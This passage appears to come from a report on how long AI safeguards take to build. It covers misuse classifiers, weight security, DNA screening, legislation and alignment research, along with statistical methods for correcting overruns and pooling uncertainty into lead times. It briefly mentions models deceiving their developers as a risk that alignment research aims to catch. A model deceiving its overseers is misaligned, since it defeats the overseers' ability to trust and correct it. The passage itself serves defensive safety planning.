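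A narrower law can move faster. California legislators introduced Senate Bill 53 in January 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. But it followed a more demanding bill that legislators introduced in February 2024 and the governor vetoed that September, so the whole effort took 23 months. Lawmakers, like engineers, know every step in advance, but a bill can be rejected at any of them.

### Defenses in society

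Some safeguards, such as DNA synthesis screening, protect people whichever company's model an attacker uses. In screening, companies that make DNA to order compare each request with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The software already exists, so the time needed depends on how long it takes to persuade or require every supplier to use it, because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen orders.

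The US government published voluntary guidance on screening synthetic DNA orders in 2010. In October 2023 a presidential order called for a stronger framework, under which researchers with federal funding would buy only from suppliers that screen. Officials published the framework in April 2024, to take effect in April 2025, 18 months after the order. In May 2025 a new administration told officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. That deadline passed without a replacement, and screening in the United States was still largely voluntary 15 years after the first guidance.

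Software patching has a similar coverage problem. A software maker can often fix a flaw within days, but the fix protects only those who install it. RAND cites ransomware that attacked systems between 2015 and 2018 through flaws identified between 2010 and 2012. An intrusion at the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in an employee's media software, more than two years after a patch became available.

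How long patching takes depends on how much coverage the planner needs. If half of the remaining unpatched systems install a fix each month, reaching 95% coverage takes 4.3 months and reaching 99.9% takes 10. In practice the last few percent take longer, since they include abandoned machines and industrial equipment that operators cannot easily switch off. If an attacker can do serious damage through any one of those systems, average patching speed is the wrong figure to plan with.

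### Alignment and interpretability research

Alignment research tries to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, and interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside models. Both could supply safeguards against a model deceiving its developers, which a filter on users' requests would not catch. Researchers can schedule individual experiments, but nobody knows how many they will need, and there is no generally accepted test for when the problem is solved.

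In July 2023, OpenAI gave a new team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning AI systems much smarter than people, but it disbanded the team ten months later. This shows that a company's deadline for open-ended research is not an estimate of how long the research will take, though it gives little evidence about how hard the problem is.

Anthropic said in its 2023 policy that higher safety levels might need research breakthroughs, because developers generally could not yet produce positive evidence that a model was safe. Its 2025 policy required a written case on misalignment risks once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic published such a report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, although it had concluded that the model was below that threshold. A company can finish this kind of report on schedule, but how convincing it is depends on research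 with no set completion date.

A safeguard that relies on research may never be ready, so its chance of being on time has two parts:

chance of being on time = chance the research ever succeeds × chance it finishes in time if it does

If the research has an 80% chance of ever succeeding, the safeguard will be late at least 20% of the time, however early work begins, so no lead time can meet the running example's 5% target. A project also becomes less likely to ever succeed the longer it goes without succeeding. Suppose that half of the projects that eventually succeed do so within 24 months. If a project that began with an 80% chance has not succeeded by then, its chance has fallen to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.2), or 67%.

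Pursuing several approaches at once makes it more likely that at least one works. If each has an independent 50% chance, three approaches give an 88% chance of at least one success, and five give 97%. The benefit is smaller in practice because approaches tend to share assumptions and fail together. Defining the goal broadly also helps. After building a prototype, Anthropic (2026) renamed a security project from "provable inference" to "inference verification". The old name suggested only one way to get the assurance it wanted about the integrity of its models' output, and there were several.

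Planners can also pair the research with engineering that doesn't depend on its results. Thiergart and colleagues consider reliable detection of poisoned or manipulated data an unsolved problem, so they require companies to fund research on it and, in the meantime, to isolate outside data until both software and people have checked it. Isolation is slower and less convenient, and they say the best current checks would not stop a sophisticated attacker, but a company can set a date for having it in place.

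### Durations compared

The ranges in the table below are rough judgments from the cases above. To use one in a calculation, a planner can treat its ends as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution:

log standard deviation = ln(longest ÷ shortest) ÷ 3.29

The 3.29 is twice 1.645 because the range covers both sides of the median. For a first misuse classifier, a range of 7 to 20 months gives ln(20 ÷ 7) ÷ 3.29, or 0.32, somewhat more than the 0.25 in the running example. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is about 12 months. The figures leave out the chance that a project fails, which is substantial for legislation and for SL5. Most of the cases behind them also lack a published plan, so the figures cannot be used to measure how far such projects overrun.

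| Class | Typical duration | Spread (log standard deviation) | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse classifiers, first system | 12 months | 7 to 20 months (0.32) | Fair: one well-documented case |
| Misuse classifiers, repairs | 2 weeks | Days to weeks | Weak: a company's own target |
| Weight security against criminals | 20 months | 1 to 3 years (0.33) | Fair: one company's record and expert interviews |
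| Weight security against the most capable states | 5 years | 3 years to no clear limit | Weak: expert judgment about something no company has done |
| New hardware controls | 3 years | 2 to 5 years (0.28) | Weak: general statements and one product |
| New outside evaluator or first full audit | 12 months | 6 to 18 months (0.33) | Weak: one institution and standard audit periods |
| Legislation | 3 years | 1 to 7 years (0.59) | Good on dates, but from few laws |
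| DNA synthesis screening | No typical figure | 18 months for a planned rule, over 15 years for full coverage | Fair: dated policies in one country |
| Software patching | Months for most systems | Days to many years | Fair: many incidents, but no single rate |
| Alignment and interpretability research | No estimate | May never succeed | None that supports a duration |

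## Correcting build plans for schedule overruns

A build time can come from records of finished projects or from a plan for a new one, and planned times tend to be too short. The 12 months in the running example is a planned time, so it needs correcting before it is compared with a forecast arrival date. The ranges in the previous section mostly describe how long safeguards took to build, so they don't need the same correction.

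### The planning fallacy and the outside view

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take and how much it will cost. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once joined a team writing a new high-school curriculum in Israel. Team members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. A colleague asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had needed from the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

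The expert had made his first forecast from the inside view, by imagining the steps of this project and how long each would take. He made his second from the outside view, by looking only at what had happened to similar projects. The inside view leaves out problems that nobody can identify in advance, even though most projects run into some.

Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure. The planner chooses a class of comparable finished projects and calculates for each one

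overrun ratio = actual duration ÷ planned duration

The planner then chooses the ratio that matches the desired level of confidence. If 80% of past projects had a ratio of 1.58 or less, the planner multiplies a 12-month plan by 1.58 to get about 19 months. If the new project resembles the past ones, it has an 80% chance of finishing within that time. Planners call the added 58% an uplift. The UK government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004.

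### How far projects overrun

*Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*, by the consultancy Oxford Global Projects (2020), compares planned and actual durations for several kinds of project, counting from the final decision to go ahead. The last column below is calculated from the two before it, assuming that the ratios are lognormal, which puts the 80th percentile 0.842 standard deviations above the median on a logarithmic scale.

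| Type of project | Projects | Median overrun | 80th percentile | Log standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 133 | 20% | 61% | 0.35 |
| Roads | 340 | 11% | 57% | 0.41 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 54 | 4% | 40% | 0.35 |
| Buildings | 112 | 5% | 68% | 0.56 |
| IT, worldwide | 1,318 | 0% | 58% | 0.54 |
| IT, UK only | 36 | 51% | 140% | 0.55 |

Worldwide, the typical IT project finished on time, but one in five took at least 58% longer than planned. The 36 UK projects did much worse, though that is a small sample. None of these project classes covers security programmes separately.

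Older software studies mostly fall between the two IT rows. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) lists several. One found an average schedule overrun of 22% across 72 projects in 23 organizations, and another found 23% across 89 projects. In a third, Little found that 106 projects at a single company took twice as long as estimated on average, and that the ratios of actual to estimated time fitted a lognormal distribution better than a bell curve.

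Costs behave differently from schedules. Flyvbjerg and colleagues collected cost ratios for 4,677 IT projects and found that the median project cost what its planners had estimated, while the average cost 1.8 times as much. A few extreme cases pulled the average up, including a small project with a budget of $1,500 that ended up costing $425,000. Above twice the estimate, the ratios follow a power law:

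chance of exceeding ratio *x* ∝ *x*^−(α − 1)

A smaller α means more extreme overruns. For cost, α is 2.3, so about 41% of the projects that cost more than twice the estimate cost more than four times the estimate. For the 962 projects with schedule data, α is 3.3, so about 20% of those that took more than twice the estimated time took more than four times as long as estimated. The evidence for a power law is weaker for schedules, because the test only failed to rule one out. But a planner who used the cost figures for a schedule would exaggerate the risk of an extreme delay.

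To explain the long tail, Flyvbjerg and colleagues simulated a system of 300 components in which an overrun in one component spreads to those that depend on it. Most components had few or no links, but a problem that reached a heavily connected one could produce a huge overrun. Teams can often repair several components at once, so the delays overlap while the costs add up, which may be why schedules have a thinner tail than costs. A misuse classifier has similar dependencies, since a change to the model or its servers can force the team to retest the classifier.

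### The UK Treasury's uplifts

Planners without good data of their own can use the standard uplifts in HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance*. Each type of project has an upper value, based on the average past overrun at an early planning stage, and a lower value for a well-managed project about to sign its main contract. The upper and lower values for duration are 4% and 1% for standard buildings, 39% and 2% for unusual ones, and 54% and 10% for equipment and development, the category that includes software and "leading edge" projects.

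The planner starts from the upper value and reduces it for each cause of delay that the team has dealt with. For equipment and development projects, the Treasury attributes 20% of the schedule overrun to innovation, 20% to an inadequate business case (unclear requirements, for example), 19% to technology, 13% to complicated contracts, 11% to weak contractors and the rest to smaller causes.

The full uplift extends a 12-month safeguard estimate to 18.5 months. If the team has completely settled its requirements and half solved its contract problems, it can remove 20 + 6.5 = 26.5% of the uplift, which lowers it to about 40%, or 16.8 months in total. A team building a new kind of safeguard can do little about innovation and technology, which would still add 21% to the schedule even if the team eliminated every other cause. The Treasury wants independent checks before anyone claims a reduction,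 which is a sensible rule for a developer under pressure to report an early date.

These percentages come from a 2002 study by the consultancy Mott MacDonald. *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research* (De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2021), a review for the Department for Transport, questions whether the same study's 200% uplift for IT costs was still accurate, or ever had been. The 54% uplift for duration is better supported, since the later UK sample of IT projects has a median overrun of 51% and a mean of 78%.

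### Disputes over baseline, sample and cause

Critics have mostly attacked the data on transport costs, but their objections apply equally to schedules. The researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui argue that measuring from the decision to build inflates overruns, and would measure from the signing of the contract instead. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, reply that the contract is the right baseline for judging contractors, while the decision to build is the right one for judging whether decision makers had good information. They add that 95% of the projects in one of Love's own studies went over budget, even measured from the contract.

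The reply is convincing for a safeguard. A developer chooses a start date using the estimate it has at the time, so it needs to know how wrong estimates made at that stage tend to be.

The critics also call the sample unrepresentative. Flyvbjerg and colleagues agree, but think the sample understates overruns, because managers of badly run projects have reason to withhold their figures. The IT data may have the same bias, since only 29 of the 367 companies that the researchers asked for project data agreed to provide it. The IT data also leave out cancelled projects. Outsiders can't check how large these biases are. De Reyck and colleagues judged the analysis of the transport data rigorous, but they couldn't repeat it because the data were confidential. They recommended testing the predictions on projects that weren't used to calculate them.

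Chapman (2024) avoided both problems in *Project delivery performance* by using public data on all 138 major English road schemes completed from 2001 to 2016. The median cost overrun was 2.4%, and in the later half of the period the typical scheme came in 6% under budget. Chapman measured overruns from the final investment decision, so the dispute over baselines does not explain the result. Oxford Global Projects reports a higher median for UK roads, 18%, which may be partly because it removed contingency money from its estimates. Chapman's data cover costs, not schedules, but they suggest that an organization that repeats similar work and studies its results can largely eliminate its typical overrun.

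Researchers have also long disagreed about why projects overrun. In TransportXtra's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui describe one school that blames changes in a project's scope and another that blames optimism and deception. Flyvbjerg, who belongs to the second, argues that honest technical errors would scatter around zero and shrink as forecasting improved, whereas transport cost forecasts had stayed too low for 70 years. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era*, answer that flawed methods produced the evidence for the planning fallacy. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2019), in *On de-bunking "Fake News" in the post-truth era*, reply that part of the critics' case relies on project supervisors' recollections of success, which tend to be too favourable.

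The worldwide IT data fit Flyvbjerg's argument poorly, because overruns and underruns are about equally common. A planner can apply an uplift without knowing why projects run late, since the ratio includes delays from every cause. Changes of scope are still a danger for safeguards, because the threat may differ from the one the team designed for.

If some of the error is deliberate, though, uplifts can encourage more of it. *Planning for the planning fallacy* gives the hypothetical example of contractors who underestimate by 20% because they know that a 25% uplift will follow. An honest estimate of 100 then becomes 80, and the uplift only returns it to 100, which leaves no correction for honest error. A developer can discourage this by having people outside the project choose the uplift and by keeping a record of each team's original estimates.

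### Choosing a class for an AI safeguard

Flyvbjerg wants a reference class broad enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough that its projects are comparable, and concedes that this is harder for unfamiliar technology. Oxford Global Projects considers 20 to 30 similar projects enough and fewer than 20 too few. No developer has finished 20 comparable safeguards, so for now the reference class has to come from other fields.

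Software projects are the closest match for misuse classifiers and monitoring. Security for model weights mixes software with equipment and, at the highest levels, new buildings. The Treasury treats a mixed programme like this as several projects and gives each part its own uplift. The planner also has to allow for the parts finishing at different times, because the safeguard is ready only when the last part is. If two independent parts each have a 50% chance of finishing by a given month, there is only a 25% chance that both are finished by then.

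The plan and the reference data must also define completion the same way. In the transport data, a project ends when it opens, but a safeguard is ready only after it has passed its tests and is in use. If projects in a software class end at delivery, the planner should add time for the remaining testing and rollout separately. The planner should also apply the uplift to an estimate without contingency, so if a team has padded a 10-month estimate to 12 months, the uplift applies to the 10 months.

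A developer's own record would eventually be the best reference class, but one or two cases can mislead. Anthropic's internal red-teaming goal, for example, had a ratio of 0.72, but cutting every plan by 28% on that evidence would be reckless. It would be more reasonable to start from the software class and move gradually towards the developer's own average as it finishes more projects.

The case for the method itself is fairly good but incomplete. Oxford Global Projects cites studies of a dam, 420 Turkish buildings and British wind farms in which it improved forecasts, but the two wind farm samples had only nine and ten projects. De Reyck and colleagues agree that the outside view is best early on, when few details are available, but they think machine learning forecasts built up from individual activities could do better once a detailed plan exists.

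### Whether AI removes the need for an uplift

Most of these data predate AI systems that can do a large share of the programming. METR's time horizons have grown, so past build times may be too long as estimates for programming work now. AI can also help with testing, for example by writing variations of newly found jailbreaks.

How much this helps depends on what else the project involves. Suppose the 12-month plan consists of five months of design and programming and seven months of testing, procurement and hiring. If AI makes the first part five times faster, the total falls to eight months. Even if the first part took no time, the total would be seven. AI can't shorten an audit that requires watching controls operate for three months, or bring forward a chip's delivery date. The bottleneck argument is therefore strong for hardware and weight security, but weaker for classifiers, where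 most of the work, including much of the testing, happens in software.

A faster build does not by itself justify a smaller uplift, because overruns are measured relative to the plan, and a new tool can shorten the planned time as much as the actual time. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant change in the size of IT cost overruns over 13 years of data, while programming tools improved greatly. A team can also overestimate how much AI will help. If it plans for eight months but AI only doubles the speed of the first part, the work takes 9.5 months, an overrun of 19%.

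AI may even increase the relative error in a build plan. Suppose most of the uncertainty is in testing and procurement and has a standard deviation of three months. If AI shortens the plan from 12 months to eight, that standard deviation rises from 25% of the plan to 38%. A team that has measured a speed-up on earlier safeguards should include it in the plan but keep the uplift until its own record supports a lower one.

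### The corrected build time

For the running example we assume a typical overrun of 30% and a log standard deviation of 0.4. The 30% lies between the medians for worldwide and UK IT projects, and the 0.4 is towards the lower end of the range in the table of overruns. The corrected median is

12 × 1.30 = 15.6 months

The new spread replaces the 25% error assumed earlier for the build. Other percentiles follow from 15.6 × exp(0.4*z*), where *z* is the number of standard deviations above the median. The team has a 26% chance of finishing within the original 12 months.

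| Basis for a 12-month plan | Median (months) | 80th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, spread of 0.25 | 12 | 15 | 18 |
| Running example, 30% and 0.40 | 15.6 | 22 | 30 |
| IT worldwide, 0% and 0.54 | 12 | 19 | 29 |
| IT in the UK, 51% and 0.55 | 18.1 | 29 | 45 |

With the worldwide IT class, the median stays at 12 months, but the 95th percentile is within a month of the running example's. For a planner with a strict target, the spread can matter more than the typical overrun. The 95th percentiles are the least certain figures here because they assume that the lognormal shape continues beyond the 80th percentile. In the UK class, only about two of the 36 projects lie beyond the 95th percentile.

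A planner who uses these results in a further calculation should start from the 15.6-month median and the spread of 0.4. The 80th percentile, 22 months, already allows for build error, so adding a margin for that error would count the same uncertainty twice.

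## Combining arrival error and build error into one lead time

A lead time has to allow for both the capability arriving early and the build running late. One approach is to set aside a margin for each. In the running example's original figures, the standard deviation is 6 months for arrival and 3 months for the build. For a 5% chance of being late, the margins are 1.645 × 6 = 9.9 months for arrival and 1.645 × 3 = 4.9 months for the build. The total is 14.8 months, which is more than the 12 months in the plan.

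This is more than the 5% target requires if the errors are unrelated. A late build can also use the arrival margin if the capability arrives on the expected date, and the build margin can cover an early arrival if the build finishes on schedule. The full 14.8 months is needed only when the capability arrives much earlier than expected and the build also finishes much later than planned.

### Pooling independent errors

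Independent errors in the two dates combine as they do for strength and load, so the gap between readiness and arrival has a standard deviation of

√(6² + 3²) = 6.7 months

and the plan needs

required lead time = 1.645 × 6.7 = 11.0 months

The 12-month lead time is just long enough, with a 3.7% chance of being late. Allowing for build error adds only 1.2 months to the 9.9 months needed for arrival error alone. A lead time of 14.8 months would reduce the chance of being late to 1.4%. That level of risk may be a sensible target, but a developer should choose it openly instead of reaching it by adding the two margins together.

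Measurement scientists combine errors in the same way. The standard international guide to measurement uncertainty (JCGM, 2008) recommends combining the standard deviations first and multiplying by a safety factor once, at the end. Older methods often deliberately overstated each uncertainty to be safe. JCGM objects that such figures can't be properly combined with others, and that overstating uncertainty causes its own problems, such as buying a more expensive instrument than the job needs. A planner should likewise ask each team for a median and a spread. If the forecasters supply an early date they consider safe and the engineers supply a late one, the planner ends up adding two safety margins together without having chosen to.

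### Errors with a common cause

The calculation changes if the same events affect both dates. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, which runs from −1 to +1. A negative value means that long builds tend to go with early arrivals, and a positive value means that they tend to go with late ones. The general formula is

standard deviation of the gap = √(σ_A² + σ_D² − 2ρσ_Aσ_D)

where σ_A is the standard deviation of the arrival time and σ_D that of the build time.

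| Correlation | Lead time needed for a 5% chance of being late | Chance of being late with 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 14.8 months | 9.1% |
| −0.5 | 13.1 months | 6.5% |
| 0 | 11.0 months | 3.7% |
| +0.5 | 8.5 months | 1.0% |
| +1 | 4.9 months | 0.003% |

Adding the margins is right only in the first row, where an early arrival always comes with a proportionately late build. But the 12-month plan already misses its target once the correlation falls below about −0.23.

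JCGM uses ten resistors calibrated against the same reference to illustrate the danger of ignoring a common cause. If the reference is wrong by 0.1 ohms, all ten are wrong by that amount in the same direction. Connected in series, they have a combined uncertainty of 1 ohm, but treating their errors as independent would give 0.32 ohms. Errors in the same direction accumulate here because the resistances are added, whereas a lead time is a difference, so errors in the same direction cancel and errors in opposite directions accumulate.

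Faster AI progress can make a dangerous capability arrive earlier than expected and its safeguards finish later, if it also draws engineers from safeguards into product work or forces the safeguard team to redesign its work for a model that improved in an unexpected way. Other causes move both dates in the same direction. For example, AI that speeds up both kinds of work makes both dates earlier, while a shortage of computing power that slows both training runs and safeguard tests makes both later.

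Nobody has measured which effect is stronger for AI safeguards. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) notes that planners of ordinary projects often have no data on correlation either, and rely on expert judgment. Under JCGM's guide, laboratories may assume zero correlation when they lack the information to estimate it, but they should not ignore a correlation that is present and significant. Assuming zero is risky for a safeguard, because there is a plausible reason to expect a negative correlation and being late does much more harm than being early. A planner could calculate the lead time at both 0 and −0.5 and use the longer one unless there is evidence against it. In the running example, this adds two months to the lead time.

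It is often easier to estimate a common cause than a correlation. JCGM recommends entering the cause as a separate quantity with its own uncertainty. GAO describes a similar method for projects, in which planners assign one risk to every activity it would affect. Suppose that AI progress one standard deviation faster than expected brings the capability forward by 4 months and, by drawing staff away, delays the safeguard by 2. After removing this cause from the original errors, √(6² − 4²) = 4.5 months of arrival error and √(3² − 2²) = 2.2 months of build error remain. The common cause closes the gap by 4 + 2 = 6 months, so the planner needs

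1.645 × √(4.5² + 2.2² + 6²) = 12.8 months

If the developer protects the safeguard team's staff, so that faster progress no longer delays the build, the common cause narrows the gap by only 4 months and the requirement falls to 10.5 months. If faster progress instead improves the team's tools enough to save 2 months, the requirement falls to 8.9 months. In this example, protecting the staff reduces the required lead time by more than two months, and the developer can control staffing, unlike the pace of AI progress.

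Correlation has little effect on the median date, so a planner who looks only at medians won't notice it. GAO simulated building a house with and without a 90% correlation between related trades. Adding the correlation moved the median completion date from February 25 to February 24, but it moved the 80th percentile from March 4 to March 9. A planner with a 5% target has to look even further into the tail.

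### The lognormal formula

The calculations so far use bell curves measured in months. If the errors are proportional to the length of the wait or the build, the lognormal version fits better:

chance of being late = Φ(−ln(A/D) ÷ √(σ_A² + σ_D²))

*A* is the median time until arrival and *D* is the median build time, both measured from the day work starts. The σ terms are now log standard deviations, and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. The ratio *A*/*D* is the lead-time factor. Structural engineers use the same formula for strength and load.

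With the original figures and work starting today, ln(24/12) is 0.693 and the pooled spread is √(0.25² + 0.25²) = 0.354. The first is 1.96 times the second, and 2.5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.96 standard deviations below its average, so the safeguard has a 2.5% chance of being late. The bell curve in months gave 3.7% because it makes very early arrivals more likely.

The chance rises steeply when the build time allows for typical overruns, with a median of 15.6 months and a spread of 0.4. It rises further if the arrival spread is 0.5, the value a planner would use if they treated the large miss in METR's trend entirely as scatter.

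| Figures used | Lead-time factor | Pooled spread | Chance of being late | Factor needed for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 2.00 | 0.35 | 2.5% | 1.79 |
| Corrected build | 1.54 | 0.47 | 18% | 2.17 |
| Corrected build, wider arrival error | 1.54 | 0.64 | 25% | 2.87 |

Either part of the build correction alone raises the chance of being late above the 5% target. Raising the median from 12 to 15.6 months while leaving the spread at 0.25 gives an 11% chance. Widening the spread from 0.25 to 0.4 while leaving the median at 12 months gives 7%.

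To meet the target with the corrected build, the planner would need a median build time of 24 ÷ 2.17 = 11 months, which gives a lead time of 13 months. With the wider arrival error as well, the median would have to be about 8 months, which gives a lead time of nearly 16. The team's actual median is 15.6 months, which leaves a lead time of only 8.4.

Better information could help, and the build is the first place to look for it. In the second row, the build contributes 72% of the pooled variance. Halving the build's spread to 0.2 would lower the chance of being late from 18% to 9%, while halving the arrival spread would lower it only to 15%. In the third row, where the arrival error is wider, the forecast contributes most of the variance, so improving the forecast would help more.

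The safeguards are much more likely to be late if METR's miss was bias instead of scatter. The corrected forecast is then 14.4 months with a spread of 0.25, so the capability would typically arrive before the 15.6-month build was finished. The safeguards would have a 57% chance of being late.

The lognormal formula can also include a correlation ρ between arrival error and build error, by subtracting 2ρσ_Aσ_D inside the square root. With a correlation of −0.5, the original plan's chance of being late rises from 2.5% to 5.5%, and the corrected plan's rises from 18% to 22%.

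### Several safeguards for one threshold

A threshold often needs more than one safeguard, such as both misuse classifiers and weight security. If five safeguards are all necessary, each has a 95% chance of being on time, and their delays are independent, the chance that all five are on time is

0.95⁵ = 77%

Project managers call this effect merge bias, and a real milestone can depend on far more than five things. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* describes the delivery of a US Coast Guard cutter that depended on 57 paths. The delivery was already five days behind schedule, and nobody had analyzed the schedule risk. Even if each path had had an independent 99% chance of being on time, the delivery would have had only a 56% chance.

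Merging is one reason ordinary schedules are too optimistic. In GAO's *Schedule Risk Analysis with Three-Point Duration Estimates*, a house-building plan with a single duration estimate for each activity finishes on February 10. Once GAO gave each activity a range of possible durations, the chance of finishing by then was about 7%.

The 77% is too pessimistic for safeguards against the same capability, because they share an arrival date. An early arrival makes all five late together, so their failures overlap. If each has the 11.0-month lead time calculated above and only the build errors are independent, the chance that all five are on time is about 88%. Raising that chance to 95% requires a lead time of about 13.9 months. Treating the five as fully independent would mean aiming for 99% on each, which requires 15.6 months.

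A shared arrival date also makes backups less useful. If any one of the five safeguards would be enough, protection is late only when all five are late. The chance of that would be about 1 in 3 million if the safeguards were fully independent, but it is about 1 in 90 with a shared arrival date. Backups protect against a failed build, but if the capability arrives early enough, every project that started at the same time will be late.

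With the corrected build figures, having to wait for the last of several safeguards becomes a serious problem. If five necessary safeguards each have a median build time of 15.6 months and a spread of 0.4, the last one typically finishes in month 24.5. That is later than the forecast arrival, so the developer is more likely than not to be missing at least one safeguard when the capability arrives. If some delays affect several safeguards together, as a hiring freeze would, the last one finishes somewhat earlier on average than if all delays were independent, because fewer separate things can go wrong.

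### Critical chain buffers

Project managers have argued about pooling since Eliyahu Goldratt's business novel *Critical Chain* appeared in 1997. Goldratt claimed that people pad their estimates for individual tasks and then waste the padding by starting late or stretching the work to fill the time. He proposed removing the padding from the tasks and putting part of it into a single buffer at the end of the project.

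*On the merits and pitfalls of critical chain scheduling* (Herroelen and Leus, 2000) describes a method in which the planner gives each task a duration it has a 50% chance of meeting. The planner then finds the critical chain, the longest sequence of tasks that must follow one another because they depend on each other's results or need the same people. Spare time, called a project buffer, goes at the end of this chain. Smaller feeding buffers go wherever a side chain joins it, so that a late side chain is less likely to delay the critical chain. Managers track how much of each buffer the project has used instead of enforcing a deadline for every task.

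The simplest rule makes the project buffer half as long as the chain. The root-square method takes the difference between the safe and unpadded estimates for each task, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. Suppose a 12-month build consists of four tasks, each with an unpadded estimate of 3 months and a safe estimate of 5 months. Padding every task would add 8 months. The half-length rule gives a buffer of 6 months, and the root-square method gives √(4 × 2²) = 4 months.

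Herroelen and Leus tested both rules in simulations of 110 standard scheduling problems with 7 to 50 activities each. They found that the half-length rule can seriously overestimate the buffer a project needs, and that the root-square method's advantage grows with project size. But they drew each activity's duration at random, with no common cause of delay. Their results therefore support pooling when delays are independent, but aren't evidence that delays are independent in practice.

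Under the independence assumption, the buffer shrinks as the planner divides the work into more tasks. Dividing the same 12-month build into 16 tasks, each with half a month of padding, cuts the root-square buffer from 4 months to 2, although the work hasn't changed. Trietsch (2005), in *The effect of systemic errors on optimal project buffers*, calls the general conclusion damaging because it implies that projects with long chains of tasks need almost no buffer. If a team underestimates every task for the same reason, the errors don't cancel. A build in which every task takes 20% longer than planned is 2.4 months late however finely the planner divides it, so a 2-month buffer is too small. Trietsch's model therefore sets a minimum buffer, as a fraction of the planned duration, for anyone who wants a high chance of finishing on time.

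Baker and Trietsch (2024), in *Research Notes for Chapter 19*, represent shared errors by multiplying the total of the independent task times by one uncertain factor common to all the tasks. Adding more tasks reduces the relative error in that total but leaves the error in the shared factor unchanged. The 0.4 spread in the corrected build time comes from the overruns of whole projects, so it already includes such shared errors. A spread built up from independent task estimates would probably be too small.

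Leach (2003), in *Schedule and cost buffer sizing*, points out that projects tend to finish later than planned, so a buffer that allows only for variability is too short. The 30% correction to the median in the running example accounts for this tendency.

Evidence from real projects is thin. *Buffer Sizing Methods to Compare Critical Chain Project Management with Critical Path* (Shurrab and Abbasi, 2016) planned 120 randomly generated projects and found that root-square buffers shortened the planned duration by 13% on average compared with conventional scheduling, while half-length buffers lengthened it by about 2%. This confirms that pooling produces shorter plans, but because the projects were not real, it cannot show whether teams would meet those plans.

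*Critical chain project management* (Grant and Gergely, 2012) reviewed 38 peer-reviewed articles and found only two that described in detail a real organization using the method. One covered a US Air Force center that overhauls C-5 transport aircraft. The center halved its estimate of the total time and added half of the cut back as a buffer, so the new plan was three quarters as long as the old one. It reported that it could take on more work. The other covered an Italian oil refinery, which reported shorter tasks and more reliable completion dates than in a similar maintenance shutdown the year before. Both organizations were repeating work they knew well, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the buffers from that of the extra management attention. A team building a new kind of safeguard has less experience and more reason to expect shared errors.

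Critics also doubt Goldratt's account of human behavior. Grant and Gergely describe an earlier review that found no scientific evidence that everyone pads estimates and then uses up the padding. Baker and Trietsch credit the method with showing that conventional scheduling needed improvement, but say it contains serious theoretical errors and makes no use of historical data. These are strong objections to the half-length rule and to cutting a team's estimates on the assumption that they are padded. They do not undermine pooling itself, which requires only honest estimates of the spreads and of what the errors have in common.

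Buffer tracking also works well for lead times. If the arrival forecast moves three months earlier and the build slips by two, the developer has used five months of a 12-month lead time. Whether the remaining seven months are enough depends on how much uncertainty is left. If build progress and newer forecasts have reduced the pooled standard deviation from 6.7 months to 4, the plan needs only 6.6 months to meet its 5% target. If the standard deviation is still 6.7, the chance of being late has risen to 15%.

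## When errors are skewed or heavy-tailed

Multiplying a standard deviation by 1.645 gives a margin that leaves a 5% chance of safeguards being late only if the errors follow a bell curve. Many real errors are lopsided, and the direction of the long tail matters for lead time. A symmetric margin is too small if some capabilities arrive far earlier than forecast, or if some safeguards take far longer to build than expected. Very late capabilities and very early safeguards are not dangerous, because the safeguards are then ready before they are needed.

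Statisticians measure this with skewness, the average cubed difference from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation. A symmetric distribution has a skewness of zero. A positive value usually means the longer tail is on the high side, which for both dates is the late side.

### Steady progress gives a late tail

Suppose a capability improves at a constant average rate, with random shocks on top. This is a random walk with drift, one of the models that Lafond and colleagues tested on technology costs. The wait until the capability first reaches a fixed level then follows an inverse Gaussian distribution, which the physicist Erwin Schrödinger derived in 1915. *On the streaming model for redshift-space distortions* (2017), a paper on the motions of galaxies, gives its properties:

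mean wait = distance to the threshold ÷ average speed

variance = mean³ × volatility² ÷ distance²

skewness = 3 × standard deviation ÷ mean

If a threshold is six doublings away, with one doubling every four months on average, the mean wait is 24 months. If the monthly shocks have a standard deviation of about 0.31 doublings, the wait has a standard deviation of 6 months, as in the running example, and a skewness of 0.75. The capability then has a 5% chance of arriving more than 8.5 months before the mean and a 5% chance of arriving more than 10.9 months after it. Under a bell curve, both figures would be 9.9 months, so a symmetric margin is over a month longer than it needs to be to keep the risk of early arrival at 5%.

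The late tail is longer because a slow path has more months in which shocks can accumulate. Uncertainty about the average speed also lengthens the late tail. Progress 25% faster than expected would shorten the 24-month wait to 19.2 months, while progress 25% slower would lengthen it to 32. This assumes that the average speed, though uncertain, stays constant until the crossing.

### Build overruns have their tail on the dangerous side

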